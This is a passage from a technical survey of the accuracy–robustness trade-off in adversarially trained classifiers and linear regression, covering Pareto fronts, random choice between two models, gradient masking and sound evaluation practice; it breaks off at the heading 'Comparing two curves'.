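Hu and colleagues prove that, for width q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. They also prove, under two technical assumptions about the front, that weighted sums miss part of it when this condition fails. They have a similar condition for q = k − 1 but no result for widths in between. For predictions drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially with the square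 of the number of tasks. They also tried 100,000 random weightings on three tasks from a robot-arm dataset, calculating the exact optimum each time. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two tasks, leaving much of the middle of the front empty.

The theorem from Hu and colleagues is limited evidence about clean and robust losses. Its condition always holds for two tasks, because flipping the sign of one prediction removes any negative correlation, and they acknowledge that a violation needs at least three tasks. Their tasks also have separate outputs and fixed inputs, whereas clean and robust losses share a single output and the attacked inputs depend on the model. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that the convex guarantee carries over to networks, but it gives no example of a sweep over two losses failing.

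Their result about width may matter more for adversarial training. They show that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can fit every training label of every task, which reduces the front to a point. The theorem covers a finite set of inputs, while a robust loss depends on the whole region around each input. But Yang and colleagues found that these regions do not meet for CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, so a large enough network could in principle bring both training losses close to zero, leaving a trade-off only on test data.

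Concave stretches of the front may not matter much in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that can reach these stretches, for reducing bias in a classifier. The two methods' fronts looked similar, although the weighted sums needed more runs to cover theirs.

### Tossing a coin between two models

Choosing between A and C at random for each query fills the gap between them without training another model. The same method gives a useful baseline on the accuracy plot.

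Let model 1 have clean accuracy a₁ and robust accuracy b₁, and let model 2 have a₂ and b₂. For each query, the system uses model 2 with probability t and model 1 otherwise. Its expected clean accuracy is (1 − t)a₁ + ta₂. The attacker knows both models and t, but has to choose a perturbation δ without seeing which model will receive it. Let e₁(δ) be 1 if δ makes model 1 wrong on a given input and 0 if it doesn't, and define e₂(δ) in the same way. The attacker's best chance of success on that input satisfies

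max over δ of [(1 − t)e₁(δ) + te₂(δ)] ≤ (1 − t) · max e₁ + t · max e₂

Suppose we choose between two models at random for each prediction, picking the second with probability t, and their robust accuracies are b₁ and b₂. The attacker has to use the same perturbation against both models, so it can do no better than if it could choose a separate one for each. Averaged over inputs, the expected robust accuracy is therefore at least (1 − t)b₁ + tb₂, which means random choice does at least as well as the straight line between the two models' points on the accuracy plot.

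Tsipras and colleagues report two CIFAR-10 networks with clean and robust accuracies of (92.2, 0) and (79.6, 41.9). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 85.9 per cent clean accuracy and at least 21 per cent robust accuracy. If training at some intermediate λ gives a network with the same clean accuracy but only 15 per cent robust accuracy, that network is worse than the random choice. In the toy problem of the first section, the rule with T = 2 is better than random choice. At 95 per cent clean accuracy, it has 45 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 33 per cent on the chord.

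The argument works for losses too. Choosing between A and C with equal probability gives an expected clean loss of 0.6 and an expected robust loss of at most 2.1, so B is no longer Pareto optimal once random choice is allowed. More generally, if a sweep misses a model because the model lies above the hull, some random choice between two models on the hull does at least as well on both losses. Hu and colleagues propose the same remedy for their regression tasks, and in the robot-arm experiment it filled the hole in the middle.

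Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the inequality for any set of classifiers and any closed and bounded perturbation set. For two classifiers, their formula gives an advantage over the chord of p times the smaller of t and 1 − t, where p is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but no single perturbation fools both. If p is 10 per cent and t is 1/2, the advantage is five percentage points of robust accuracy.

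That advantage tends to be small, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained four ResNet-18 networks separately on CIFAR-10. Choosing among them at random gave 80.99 per cent clean accuracy and 51.43 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 80.96 and 48.72 per cent for a single network, so the gain over the chord was about 2.7 points.

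These guarantees hold only if the choice is independent of the input and the attacker can't influence it, a condition that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls crucial. It also warns that some attack algorithms can fail to find a damaging perturbation for a randomized system even when one exists, so the system looks more robust than it is. Computing the chord avoids that problem because each model is attacked separately, but the chord will be too high if the attack on either model is too weak.

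### When the attacker can try again

The chord describes a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If the system is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N.

For the coin toss above, suppose that every successful attack on the adversarially trained network also fools the ordinary one. Robust accuracy then comes only from the 41.9 per cent of images that the adversarially trained network classifies correctly under attack, and only when the toss selects that network on every attempt. Robust accuracy is 21 per cent after one attempt, 10.5 after two and 1.3 after five. The adversarially trained network alone would give 41.9 per cent however many times the attacker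 tried.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while a version that used the same noise every time stayed level. Fixing the randomness doesn't work for a coin toss between two models, because a coin that always lands the same way always selects the same model. Tying the toss to the exact pixel values doesn't help either, since the attacker can change one pixel slightly to get a new toss. So random choice is a good baseline for judging a trained model but a poor defence wherever attackers can retry easily.

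### Why measured curves depart from the theory

The guarantees cover exact minimizers of training losses with a perfect attack. A published curve usually shows test accuracies of networks trained for a fixed number of steps against an approximate attack. Each of these differences can put points out of order.

Accuracy can get worse while the loss improves. Suppose one model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on each of ten two-class images. It classifies them all correctly, with an average loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on nine images and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10. A model that is Pareto optimal in the clean and robust losses may therefore not be Pareto optimal in the two accuracies, and the accuracies can go up and down during a sweep even when the losses change steadily. Loss and accuracy often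 agree reasonably well, though. In Xin and colleagues' experiments with translation between English and other languages, the trade-off between two languages appeared in both the loss and the error rate for predicting the next token, but it was noisier in a standard score for the quality of whole translations.

When the attack is approximate, the guarantees apply to the robust loss computed with that attack, not to the true robust loss. Under gradient masking, raising λ can therefore improve the robustness measured in training while true robustness falls.

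Stopping early weakens both guarantees. If each run ends with a mixed loss within τ of the lowest possible, adding the two inequalities as before shows that the damage can rise between λ₁ and λ₂ by at most 2τ/(λ₂ − λ₁). With τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 for weights 0.1 apart and 2.0 for weights 0.01 apart, so points on a fine grid can easily come out in the wrong order. Control is also loose at the ends of the sweep. At λ = 0.05 and the same τ, another model could have the same clean loss and a robust loss 0.2 lower.

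The learning rate affects how close a run gets to the minimum. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A curve can therefore be badly tuned even when results vary little across seeds. For each pair of languages, Xin and colleagues trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine mixing weights and six learning rates, and kept those that no other model beat on both losses. For test results, they also selected the training step with the lowest average validation loss across the two languages, whatever the training weight. This rule matches the training objective only when the weights are equal.

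Weight decay has a smaller effect. If training uses the same penalty on large parameters at every λ, adding the two inequalities cancels it. The damage still cannot rise with λ, but the clean loss may fall or the robust loss may rise as λ increases.

Finally, a trade-off on the training set may not exist on the test set. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French, with 41 million examples, and into Romanian, with 610,000. The training losses showed a clear trade-off, but on test data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 were best for both languages. They attribute this to how strongly each mixture regularizes the language with less data. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a handwritten-digit network on attacked images lowered its test error on clean ones.

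### Diagnosing a curve that bends backwards

A curve on an accuracy plot bends backwards when a change in λ lowers both accuracies. The curve from the ImageNet sweep by Kurakin and colleagues bends backwards at its upper end, between 24 and 32 attacked images per batch. An exact sweep can't produce such a bend in the training losses, so it is worth finding the cause of the bend before treating it as a property of the method.

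The check that takes the least compute uses the final training losses, including any penalty for large parameters. Each model's c and r are enough to compute its mixed loss at every weight in the sweep, without further training. The model trained at λ = 0.8 should have the lowest mixed loss at 0.8. If the model trained at 0.6 has a lower one, the run at 0.8 did not reach the minimum, and longer training or a different learning rate may fix it.

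If each model has the lowest mixed loss at the weight it was trained with, the next thing to check is the training attack. Measuring the robust training loss again with a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack's versions of PGD, will show whether the models still rank in the same order. If they don't, the training attack was too weak.

A bend that appears only on test data may be real. If it is, the model trained with the larger weight overfits or is regularized differently, as in the Romanian experiment, and it makes sense to discard the models that are worse on both measures. If the test losses follow the order expected from the weights and only the accuracies bend, the cause is the mismatch between cross-entropy and error rate, or too few test images to separate two almost equally good models.

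## An exact curve for linear regression

Linear regression avoids the complications that put points on measured curves out of order. Javanmard and colleagues studied a version with formulas for the worst attack and for the best model at each mixing weight. Together, these formulas give the whole accuracy–robustness curve.

In their model an input x is a list of p features, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a number instead of a class:

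y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w

Here ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients θ₀, and w is normally distributed noise with variance σ². A linear model with coefficients θ predicts ⟨x, θ⟩, and its loss is the squared error. The attacker may add any change δ with Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) at most ε. Regression has no classes, so the two accuracies are replaced by two risks, each an average loss over all possible data. The standard risk is the average loss on clean inputs, and the adversarial risk is the average loss on attacked ones.

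### The two risks

On a clean input the model's error is e = w + ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean zero and variance

s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The standard risk is just s². It can't go below σ², because no model can predict the noise.

A change δ moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The attacker gets the largest movement, ε‖θ‖, by pointing δ along θ or directly against it, and chooses whichever makes the existing error larger. The size of the error therefore grows from |e| to |e| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring this and averaging gives s² + 2ε‖θ‖·E|e| + ε²‖θ‖², where E|e| is the average size of the clean error. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, that average is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s. So

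adversarial risk = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖²

The last two terms are the loss added by the attack. The final term remains even if the model makes no errors on clean inputs. The middle term grows with the clean error, because squared loss rises faster when the error is already large. If the attacker can move the prediction by 0.5, an error of 0 goes from a loss of 0 to 0.25, but an error of 2 goes from a loss of 4 to 6.25.

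### Shrinking the true coefficients

The mixed risk at weight λ is the standard risk plus λ times the damage. It depends on θ only through the length ‖θ‖ and the distance from θ to θ₀. Among all vectors of a given length, the closest to θ₀ is the one that points in the same direction as θ₀. The best model is therefore θ₀ multiplied by some number. A number above 1 would increase both the length and the distance, so the number must lie between 0 and 1.

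Javanmard and colleagues write this as θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ measures the shrinkage. Setting the derivative of the mixed risk to zero gives two equations. Their weight a multiplies the standard risk, so 1 + a in their formula becomes 1/λ here:

γ = (ε² + √(2/π)·εA) / (1/λ + √(2/π)·ε/A)

A = √( (1 + γ)²σ² + γ²‖θ₀‖² ) / ‖θ₀‖

A is the ratio s/‖θ‖. Each unknown appears in the other's equation, so the solution is a fixed point, which repeated substitution finds quickly. As λ goes to 0, γ goes to 0 and the model's coefficients approach the true ones. Both risks are convex in θ, so sweeping λ reaches every Pareto optimal model.

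### The curve in one dimension

Suppose there is one feature, the true slope is 1, the noise variance is 1 and ε = 0.5. A model with slope k then has

standard risk = 1 + (1 − k)²

adversarial risk = standard risk + 0.798k·√(standard risk) + 0.25k²

At λ = 0.5, starting from γ = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives 0.271, 0.333 and 0.348, eventually settling at 0.354. The best slope is 1/1.354, or 0.739. The last two columns of the table compare each model with the two ends of the sweep, showing the fall in adversarial risk and the rise in standard risk.

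| λ | Slope | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Share of gain | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.048 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.939 | 1.004 | 1.975 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.858 | 1.020 | 1.895 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 1.068 | 1.814 | 81% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.628 | 1.138 | 1.772 | 95% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 100% | 100% |

Weighting the clean and robust losses equally achieves 81 per cent of the available gain in robustness with 29 per cent of the full drop in accuracy. Choosing at random between the models at the two ends of the curve, with the same drop in accuracy, would guarantee only 29 per cent of the gain.

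This favorable tradeoff comes mostly from the shapes of the two risk curves, rather than from anything specific to attacks. The standard risk is flat at its minimum, so moving the slope slightly away from 1 barely raises it, while the adversarial risk is already falling steeply. Near slope 0.517, the adversarial risk is the flat one and the standard risk is steep. For two parabolas with the same curvature and different minima, equal weights select the midpoint between the minima. Compared with moving all the way from one minimum to the other, stopping at the midpoint always gives three quarters of the reduction in one risk and a quarter of the increase in the other.

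The same table applies with a large number of features p if ‖θ₀‖² and the noise variance both equal p and both risks are divided by p, the scaling Javanmard and colleagues use. With 1,000 features, a typical input has a length of about 32. An attack of length 0.5 is 1.6 per cent of that but still doubles the risk of the true coefficients.

The trade-off depends heavily on label noise. Without noise, the true slope has a standard risk of zero and an adversarial risk of 0.25. Shrinking the slope to 0.9 raises the adversarial risk to 0.284, because it creates errors that the attacker can enlarge. With noise, errors already exist, and a little shrinkage hardly adds to them. If the labels have no noise and ε is below √(2/π), the true coefficients minimize both risks, so there is no trade-off.

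With a strong attacker, a range of λ values at the other end of the curve can also give the same model. When the noise is back at 1 and ε is above about 0.89, the best slope at λ = 1 is exactly zero, so the model ignores its input. At ε = 1, the best slope is zero for every λ above 0.89.

### Varying the training radius on finite data

The curve so far is a limit on what any linear model can do, and computing it requires the coefficients θ₀, which someone with n training examples has to estimate. Javanmard and colleagues analysed pure adversarial training on such a sample, with λ fixed at 1. They traced a second curve by varying the training radius and testing every model at radius 0.5.

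They let n and p grow together with a fixed ratio n/p and proved that both risks converge to values that depend on the solution of an optimization problem in only five variables. Gradient descent with 1,000 features gave results close to these predictions. The finite-data curves lie above the Pareto curve and approach it as the number of examples per parameter grows. In the limit, every λ has a training radius that gives the same two risks.

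The one-dimensional example shows why. With unlimited data, pure adversarial training at a smaller radius also shrinks the true slope, but by less. As the training radius rises from 0 to 0.5, the slope falls continuously from 1 to 0.517, passing through every value in the table. Training purely on attacks of radius 0.29 gives a slope of 0.739, the same model as weighting the clean and robust losses equally at radius 0.5. In linear regression, the only useful thing to adjust is the amount of shrinkage, and the loss weights and the training radius both adjust it. Neural networks can change in many more ways, so the training radius needs separate treatment there.

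With limited data, least squares, which is the clean-loss end of the curve, has a higher standard risk than the true coefficients. When the noise variance is 1, its standard risk is 2 with two examples per parameter and 1.11 with ten, compared with 1 for the true coefficients. Part of its error comes from fitting the noise in the sample, and shrinking the coefficients reduces that part. Adversarial training shrinks them, so a little of it can lower the standard risk as well as the adversarial risk.

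How much adversarial training lowers the standard risk depends on n/p. Javanmard and colleagues derive the initial rate of improvement when there are more examples than parameters. With ‖θ₀‖² = p and a noise variance of 1 per parameter, the standard risk initially falls by about 3.2 per unit of training radius at two examples per parameter, and by 0.2 at ten. At ten, it starts to rise again at a radius of about 0.15. The benefit is greatest when n is close to p, where the risk of least squares grows without limit. Small and moderate radii still lower the standard risk when there are fewer examples than parameters. With unlimited data and noisy labels, any positive radius raises it.

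On a small dataset, ordinary training may not be Pareto optimal, because increasing the training radius can lower both clean and robust error until the radius is large enough to control overfitting. Since this benefit comes from shrinkage, a standard penalty on large coefficients should provide much of it without an attack. A comparison that leaves this penalty out of the ordinary model will overstate how much adversarial training improves clean performance.

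### An attacker with an average budget

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker more freedom by letting it shift the whole distribution of inputs by up to ε in Wasserstein distance. The paper's version of this distance limits the root mean square size of the changes to ε, with no separate limit on each input. The attacker can therefore leave some inputs almost unchanged and make larger changes to those where the model's error is already large.

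The best plan is to make each change proportional to the error, which multiplies all the errors by the same factor. The root mean square error rises from s to s + ε‖θ‖, so

adversarial risk = (s + ε‖θ‖)²

Expanding the square gives the earlier formula with √(2/π) replaced by 1. In the one-dimensional example, the true slope now has an adversarial risk of 2.25 instead of 2.05. The best slope at λ = 1 falls from 0.517 to 0.423, and the new slope has a standard risk of 1.33 and an adversarial risk of 1.87. The best slope now reaches zero at a radius of 0.71 instead of 0.89.

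This version does not require normally distributed data, because its formula uses only averages of squares and products. The analysis of the original attacker assumes normality. If the errors have another distribution, the ratio of E|e| to s may not be 0.80 and can change with the direction of θ, in which case the best model may not point along θ₀.

Mehrabi and colleagues also allow correlated features. If Σ is the matrix of average products of the features, the best model is either zero or

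θ = (Σ + γI)⁻¹ E[yx]

with γ again a fixed point. This is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes squared coefficients. It shrinks some directions more than others. When γ = 0.35, the model keeps 74 per cent of the true coefficient in a direction where the inputs have variance 1, but only 22 per cent where they have variance 0.1. Directions in which the data vary little are cheap to give up, since they contribute little to clean predictions, yet an attacker can exploit them as easily as any other.

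Ridge regression also appears when the attacker can change each input only up to a fixed limit. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial loss for Gaussian features, with a fresh example at each step. When training converges, it reaches a ridge solution whose penalty solves a fixed-point equation. Sabelli also proves that, with noiseless labels, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimizer in adversarial least squares, although some do in ordinary least squares.

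### Other norms

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extended the analysis to attackers limited by any norm. The adversarial risk has the same form, except that the dual norm of θ replaces its Euclidean length. The dual norm is the most that an input change of size 1 can move the prediction. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the earlier logistic regression example. In general, the minimizer no longer has a simple formula, and its coefficients may not all shrink by the same factor.

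The paper simplifies the adversarial risk by dropping its middle term. The true adversarial risk is between 1 and about 1.8 times the simplified one. The mixed risk then becomes the standard risk plus λε² times the squared dual norm, so there is no fixed point to solve for.

This is accurate enough for orders of magnitude but too rough to place a model on the curve. In the one-dimensional example at λ = 1, the simplified risk gives a slope of 0.8, while the exact answer is 0.517. The model with slope 0.8 has an adversarial risk of 1.85, which is 5 per cent worse than the best possible 1.76. This is well within the guarantee, but the model achieves only about two thirds of the available gain.

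The approximation helps explain when accuracy and robustness conflict badly. For a Euclidean attacker, Dohmatob and Scetbon consider features whose variance in the kth direction falls as a power of k, with a squared true coefficient that falls like 1/kᵃ. If a is above 1, the length of θ₀ stays bounded however many features there are, and the true coefficients are within a constant factor of the most robust ones. If a is 1 or less, the length grows without limit as features are added, and some small attacks ruin the true model's predictions although another linear model withstands them.

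They checked this in simulations with 10,000 features. As the sample grew, the least-squares estimate approached the true coefficients, so it became accurate in both cases. Its robustness also approached theirs, which was nearly optimal in the first case and very poor in the second.

An ℓ∞ attack can cause the same problem even when the features are independent and have equal variance. Suppose the true coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so that their sum grows like the logarithm of the number of features. If the attack radius shrinks like one over that logarithm, the true model's adversarial risk stays bounded away from zero, while the best achievable adversarial risk goes to zero if the label noise does.

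### Classification and nonlinear models

Shrinkage helps in regression because a smaller coefficient makes the prediction move less under attack. But a linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨x, θ⟩. Multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change that sign, with or without an attack, so only the direction of θ can affect the two error rates.

Mehrabi and colleagues analyzed two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means, μ and −μ. If the features are independent with equal variance and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, the classifier that points along μ has both the lowest standard error and the lowest adversarial error, so the Pareto curve is a single point. There is a trade-off with an ℓ∞ attacker, who can exploit some directions more easily than others. They justify a weighted sweep for this problem by saying that the classification error is convex in θ. It isn't, so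 the sweep could miss part of the ℓ∞ curve. The single-point result doesn't depend on convexity.

When a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the length of θ affects the losses but not the accuracies. Changing λ can therefore shrink θ and move the classifier along a curve of clean and robust losses without changing either accuracy, so a smooth trade-off in the losses is weak evidence of one in the accuracies.

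Mehrabi and colleagues also tried a model that is nonlinear in its inputs, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. They used it to learn random quadratic functions of ten inputs, with 500,000 samples and between 250 and 1,000 hidden units. Wider networks had lower standard and adversarial risks, but the Pareto curve did not get shorter, so the trade-off can persist even with much more capacity. But only the output weights of this network are trainable, which keeps the standard risk convex, and the adversarial risk is an approximation for small ε. A network that also learns its first layer can change which features it computes, which none of these models can do.

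## How to measure a curve and compare two methods

Measuring a neural network's accuracy–robustness curve can take dozens of training runs, and choices that look minor can move a point further than the gap between two methods. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the weights, including λ = 0 and λ = 1, and add more wherever neighbouring points are far apart.
2. Tune and train each method with the same effort.
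3. Keep one checkpoint from each run, using held-out data and a rule fixed in advance.
4. Attack every model with the same strong attacks at the same radius.
5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds.
6. Plot every point before removing any that another model beats.

### Weights and tuning

Evenly spaced weights can leave a long gap at the clean end of the curve. In the linear regression example, a quarter of the gain in robustness came between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. A first pass might use λ = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A method with a different balance parameter, such as the penalty weight in TRADES, needs a range of values wide enough to cover the same clean accuracies.

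Equal tuning means the same architecture, data and search effort for each method. A comparison with figures copied from another paper doesn't meet this condition. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.71 per cent clean and 44.19 per cent robust accuracy for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports 83.77 and 42.42 per cent. These results differ by 0.94 points in clean accuracy and 1.77 points in robust accuracy, and many papers report improvements smaller than these differences.

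Published default settings can also fail on new data. *SORA* re-tuned several fast training methods on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images. ZeroGrad produced no robust model at any setting of its main parameter, and AAER often produced a model that predicted the most common class for every image. Such a model has equal clean and robust accuracy, so a point on the plot where the two are equal is a reason to check the model's predictions.

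Equal tuning effort is hard to define when one method is much slower than another. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tuned DyART, a method so slow that each trial in the first stage of the search used the DyART loss for only three epochs (passes through the training data), after 25 epochs of ordinary training. Giving each method the same number of trials can favour a different method than giving each the same amount of computation, so researchers should state which they did.

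### Which checkpoint to keep

A training run usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different times. In ordinary training, the last one is normally close to the best. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut and then fell, even though the robust training loss kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives their results for a wide network under PGD at 8/255, with the final figures averaged over the last five epochs.

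| Training method | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Most robust | 86.1% | 56.8% |
| PGD | Final | 86.6% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | Most robust | 84.1% | 55.0% |
| TRADES | Final | 85.0% | 49.4% |

Plain PGD training is better than TRADES on both measures when we compare the most robust checkpoint of each. If we instead compare the most robust TRADES checkpoint with the final PGD one, TRADES appears to add 6.4 points of robustness. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the newer algorithms of the time.

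They chose these checkpoints using the test set, which leaks test information into the choice. To avoid this, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network. That checkpoint had 53.1 per cent robust test accuracy, against 53.3 per cent for the best checkpoint in the run, so a small validation set was enough to find a checkpoint close to the best.

The selection rule matters as well as the data. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks at λ = 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and used clean validation accuracy to decide when to stop. In the PGD run above, that rule would rank the end of training above the most robust checkpoint, even though robust accuracy is eight points lower there and clean accuracy is only half a point higher. *Does simple trump complex?* keeps the two models from each sweep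 with the highest clean and the highest robust validation accuracy, which finds the ends of a curve but not its middle.

For each λ in a sweep, it makes sense to keep the checkpoint with the highest value of (1 − λ) · clean accuracy + λ · robust accuracy on validation data. Both accuracies must come from the same checkpoint, because pairing the best clean accuracy from one epoch with the best robust accuracy from another gives a point that no single checkpoint reached.

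Some newer methods hardly overfit in this way. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a method called ReBAT has an accuracy under AutoAttack of 50.72 per cent at its best checkpoint and 50.70 per cent at its final one. Comparing only final checkpoints would overstate the advantage of such a method, because its rivals could improve by stopping early.

### Attacks that change the ranking

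A weak attack can distort a comparison because it overstates some models' robustness more than others'. These CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 come from Croce and Hein. The fourth column uses only AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack.

| Training method | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Cross-entropy attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
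| PGD with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Plain PGD | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

Adversarial interpolation beats the other two methods on both measures in the reported figures, but it is the least robust of the three under AutoAttack. Using the same attack for all the models would not have corrected the ranking, because adversarial interpolation still ranks first under the cross-entropy attack, even with 100 steps. AutoAttack's other version of PGD, which uses a scale-independent loss, cut adversarial interpolation's accuracy to 37.54 per cent.

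That pattern points to gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five signs of it:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
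- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another warning sign, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under AutoAttack. It found this gap in adversarial interpolation, where an unlimited PGD attack also failed to bring accuracy to zero.

Plotting accuracy against radius checks two of the five signs at once, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the expected pattern: accuracy under PGD falls from 44.83 per cent at 8/255 to 26.59, 14.66 and 8.12 per cent as the radius doubles three times, and an unlimited attack reduces it to zero. A plot that covers only small radii can mislead. When the radius doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the accuracy of one of Durgule's networks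 drops only from 75.26 to 68.24 per cent, but we would expect a gentle slope over that range because the network was trained on attacks of radius 0.2. The accuracy of another network, trained at radius 0.1, drops from 72.98 to 8.35 per cent over the same range.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined a defence that injects random noise into the network. The defence showed none of the five signs, but an attack designed for randomized models revealed that most of its apparent gain in robustness came from gradient masking.

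Masking can also affect one end of a curve more than the other. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES on CIFAR-100 ten times at each of several penalty weights. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, they found masking in all ten runs at a weight of 1, in seven at a weight of 3 and in none at 6. Low weights produce the high-clean-accuracy end of a TRADES curve, so measuring the curve with PGD would exaggerate robustness mainly at that end and understate how much robustness is lost for high clean accuracy.

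Two of their runs at a weight of 3 differed only in the random seed. The normal run had 53.6 per cent clean accuracy, 24.4 under ten-step PGD and 20.3 under AutoAttack. The masked run had 55.9, 28.7 and 10.4. On a PGD plot the masked network scores higher on both measures, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is about half that of the normal one, so choosing checkpoints or seeds by PGD accuracy can favour masked networks. To detect masking with fairly little compute, Li and colleagues flagged any run whose accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under the gradient-free Square Attack.

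### How much of a difference is noise?

A test set is a sample, so every measured accuracy has a sampling error. If the true accuracy is p and the test uses n images, one standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50 per cent robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a result on 1,000 images is uncertain by about three points either way.

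Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because both tend to fail on the hard images. If exactly one of the models is right on a share q of the n images, and the two accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). With q = 10 per cent, that is 0.3 points on 10,000 images, compared with 0.7 for two separate test sets of that size. Papers rarely publish q, but anyone with both models can measure it.

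Training also adds noise. Waseda and colleagues trained their method, AR-AT, and an older one, LBGAT, five times each on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy averaged 49.02 per cent for AR-AT and 48.85 for LBGAT, both with standard deviations of just under 0.5. The standard error of that 0.17-point difference is about 0.3, so the runs don't show that either method is more robust. Clean accuracy was 87.82 per cent for AR-AT and 85.00 for LBGAT, a difference much larger than the noise. Using more seeds reduces the training noise but not the error from a small test set.

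Keeping only the best of many noisy results biases the reported accuracy upward. The bias grows with the number of runs, so it favors the method with more runs. Suppose ten models are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the ten will be about 0.8 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points, as it might be on 1,000 images, the excess is about 2.4 points.

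On a plot with two accuracies, this bias can create a curve where no trade-off exists. If twenty networks have identical true accuracies and both measurements have independent noise, removing every point that another beats on both accuracies leaves 3.6 points on average. These points always slope downwards, like a real trade-off. Plotting all twenty points would show a round cloud instead.

The remedy is to choose models on validation data and report them on test data. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out that some models that are Pareto optimal on validation data will not be on test data, and they propose a protocol for evaluating such sets of models. Dropping those models after seeing the test results would bring the bias back. The definition of Pareto optimal also needs to be stated. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) compares the Pareto frontiers of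 models from hyperparameter sweeps, and counts a model as optimal unless another improves every objective. Under that looser rule, a model stays on the frontier even if another has equal clean accuracy and better robust accuracy.

### Why one default setting per method isn't enough

Many papers compare methods at one setting each, which can make a change of setting look like a better method. In the toy problem of the first section, going from T = 2 to T = 3 adds 31 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about three points. If two papers had published these two rules under different names, the second would seem to have found a way to gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, even though anyone using the first rule could have gotten the same result by changing T.

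Real comparisons have the same problem. In the results that Suzuki and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, AWP has 85.57 per cent clean and 54.04 per cent robust accuracy, and LBGAT has 88.22 and 52.18. The two methods could share one curve, either could be better throughout, or their curves could cross. We can distinguish these cases only by sweeping both methods.

When one method's default setting beats another's on both accuracy and robustness, we learn more, but only about that region of the curves. The losing method may still be better elsewhere, or its default may be a poor setting.

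### Comparing two curves

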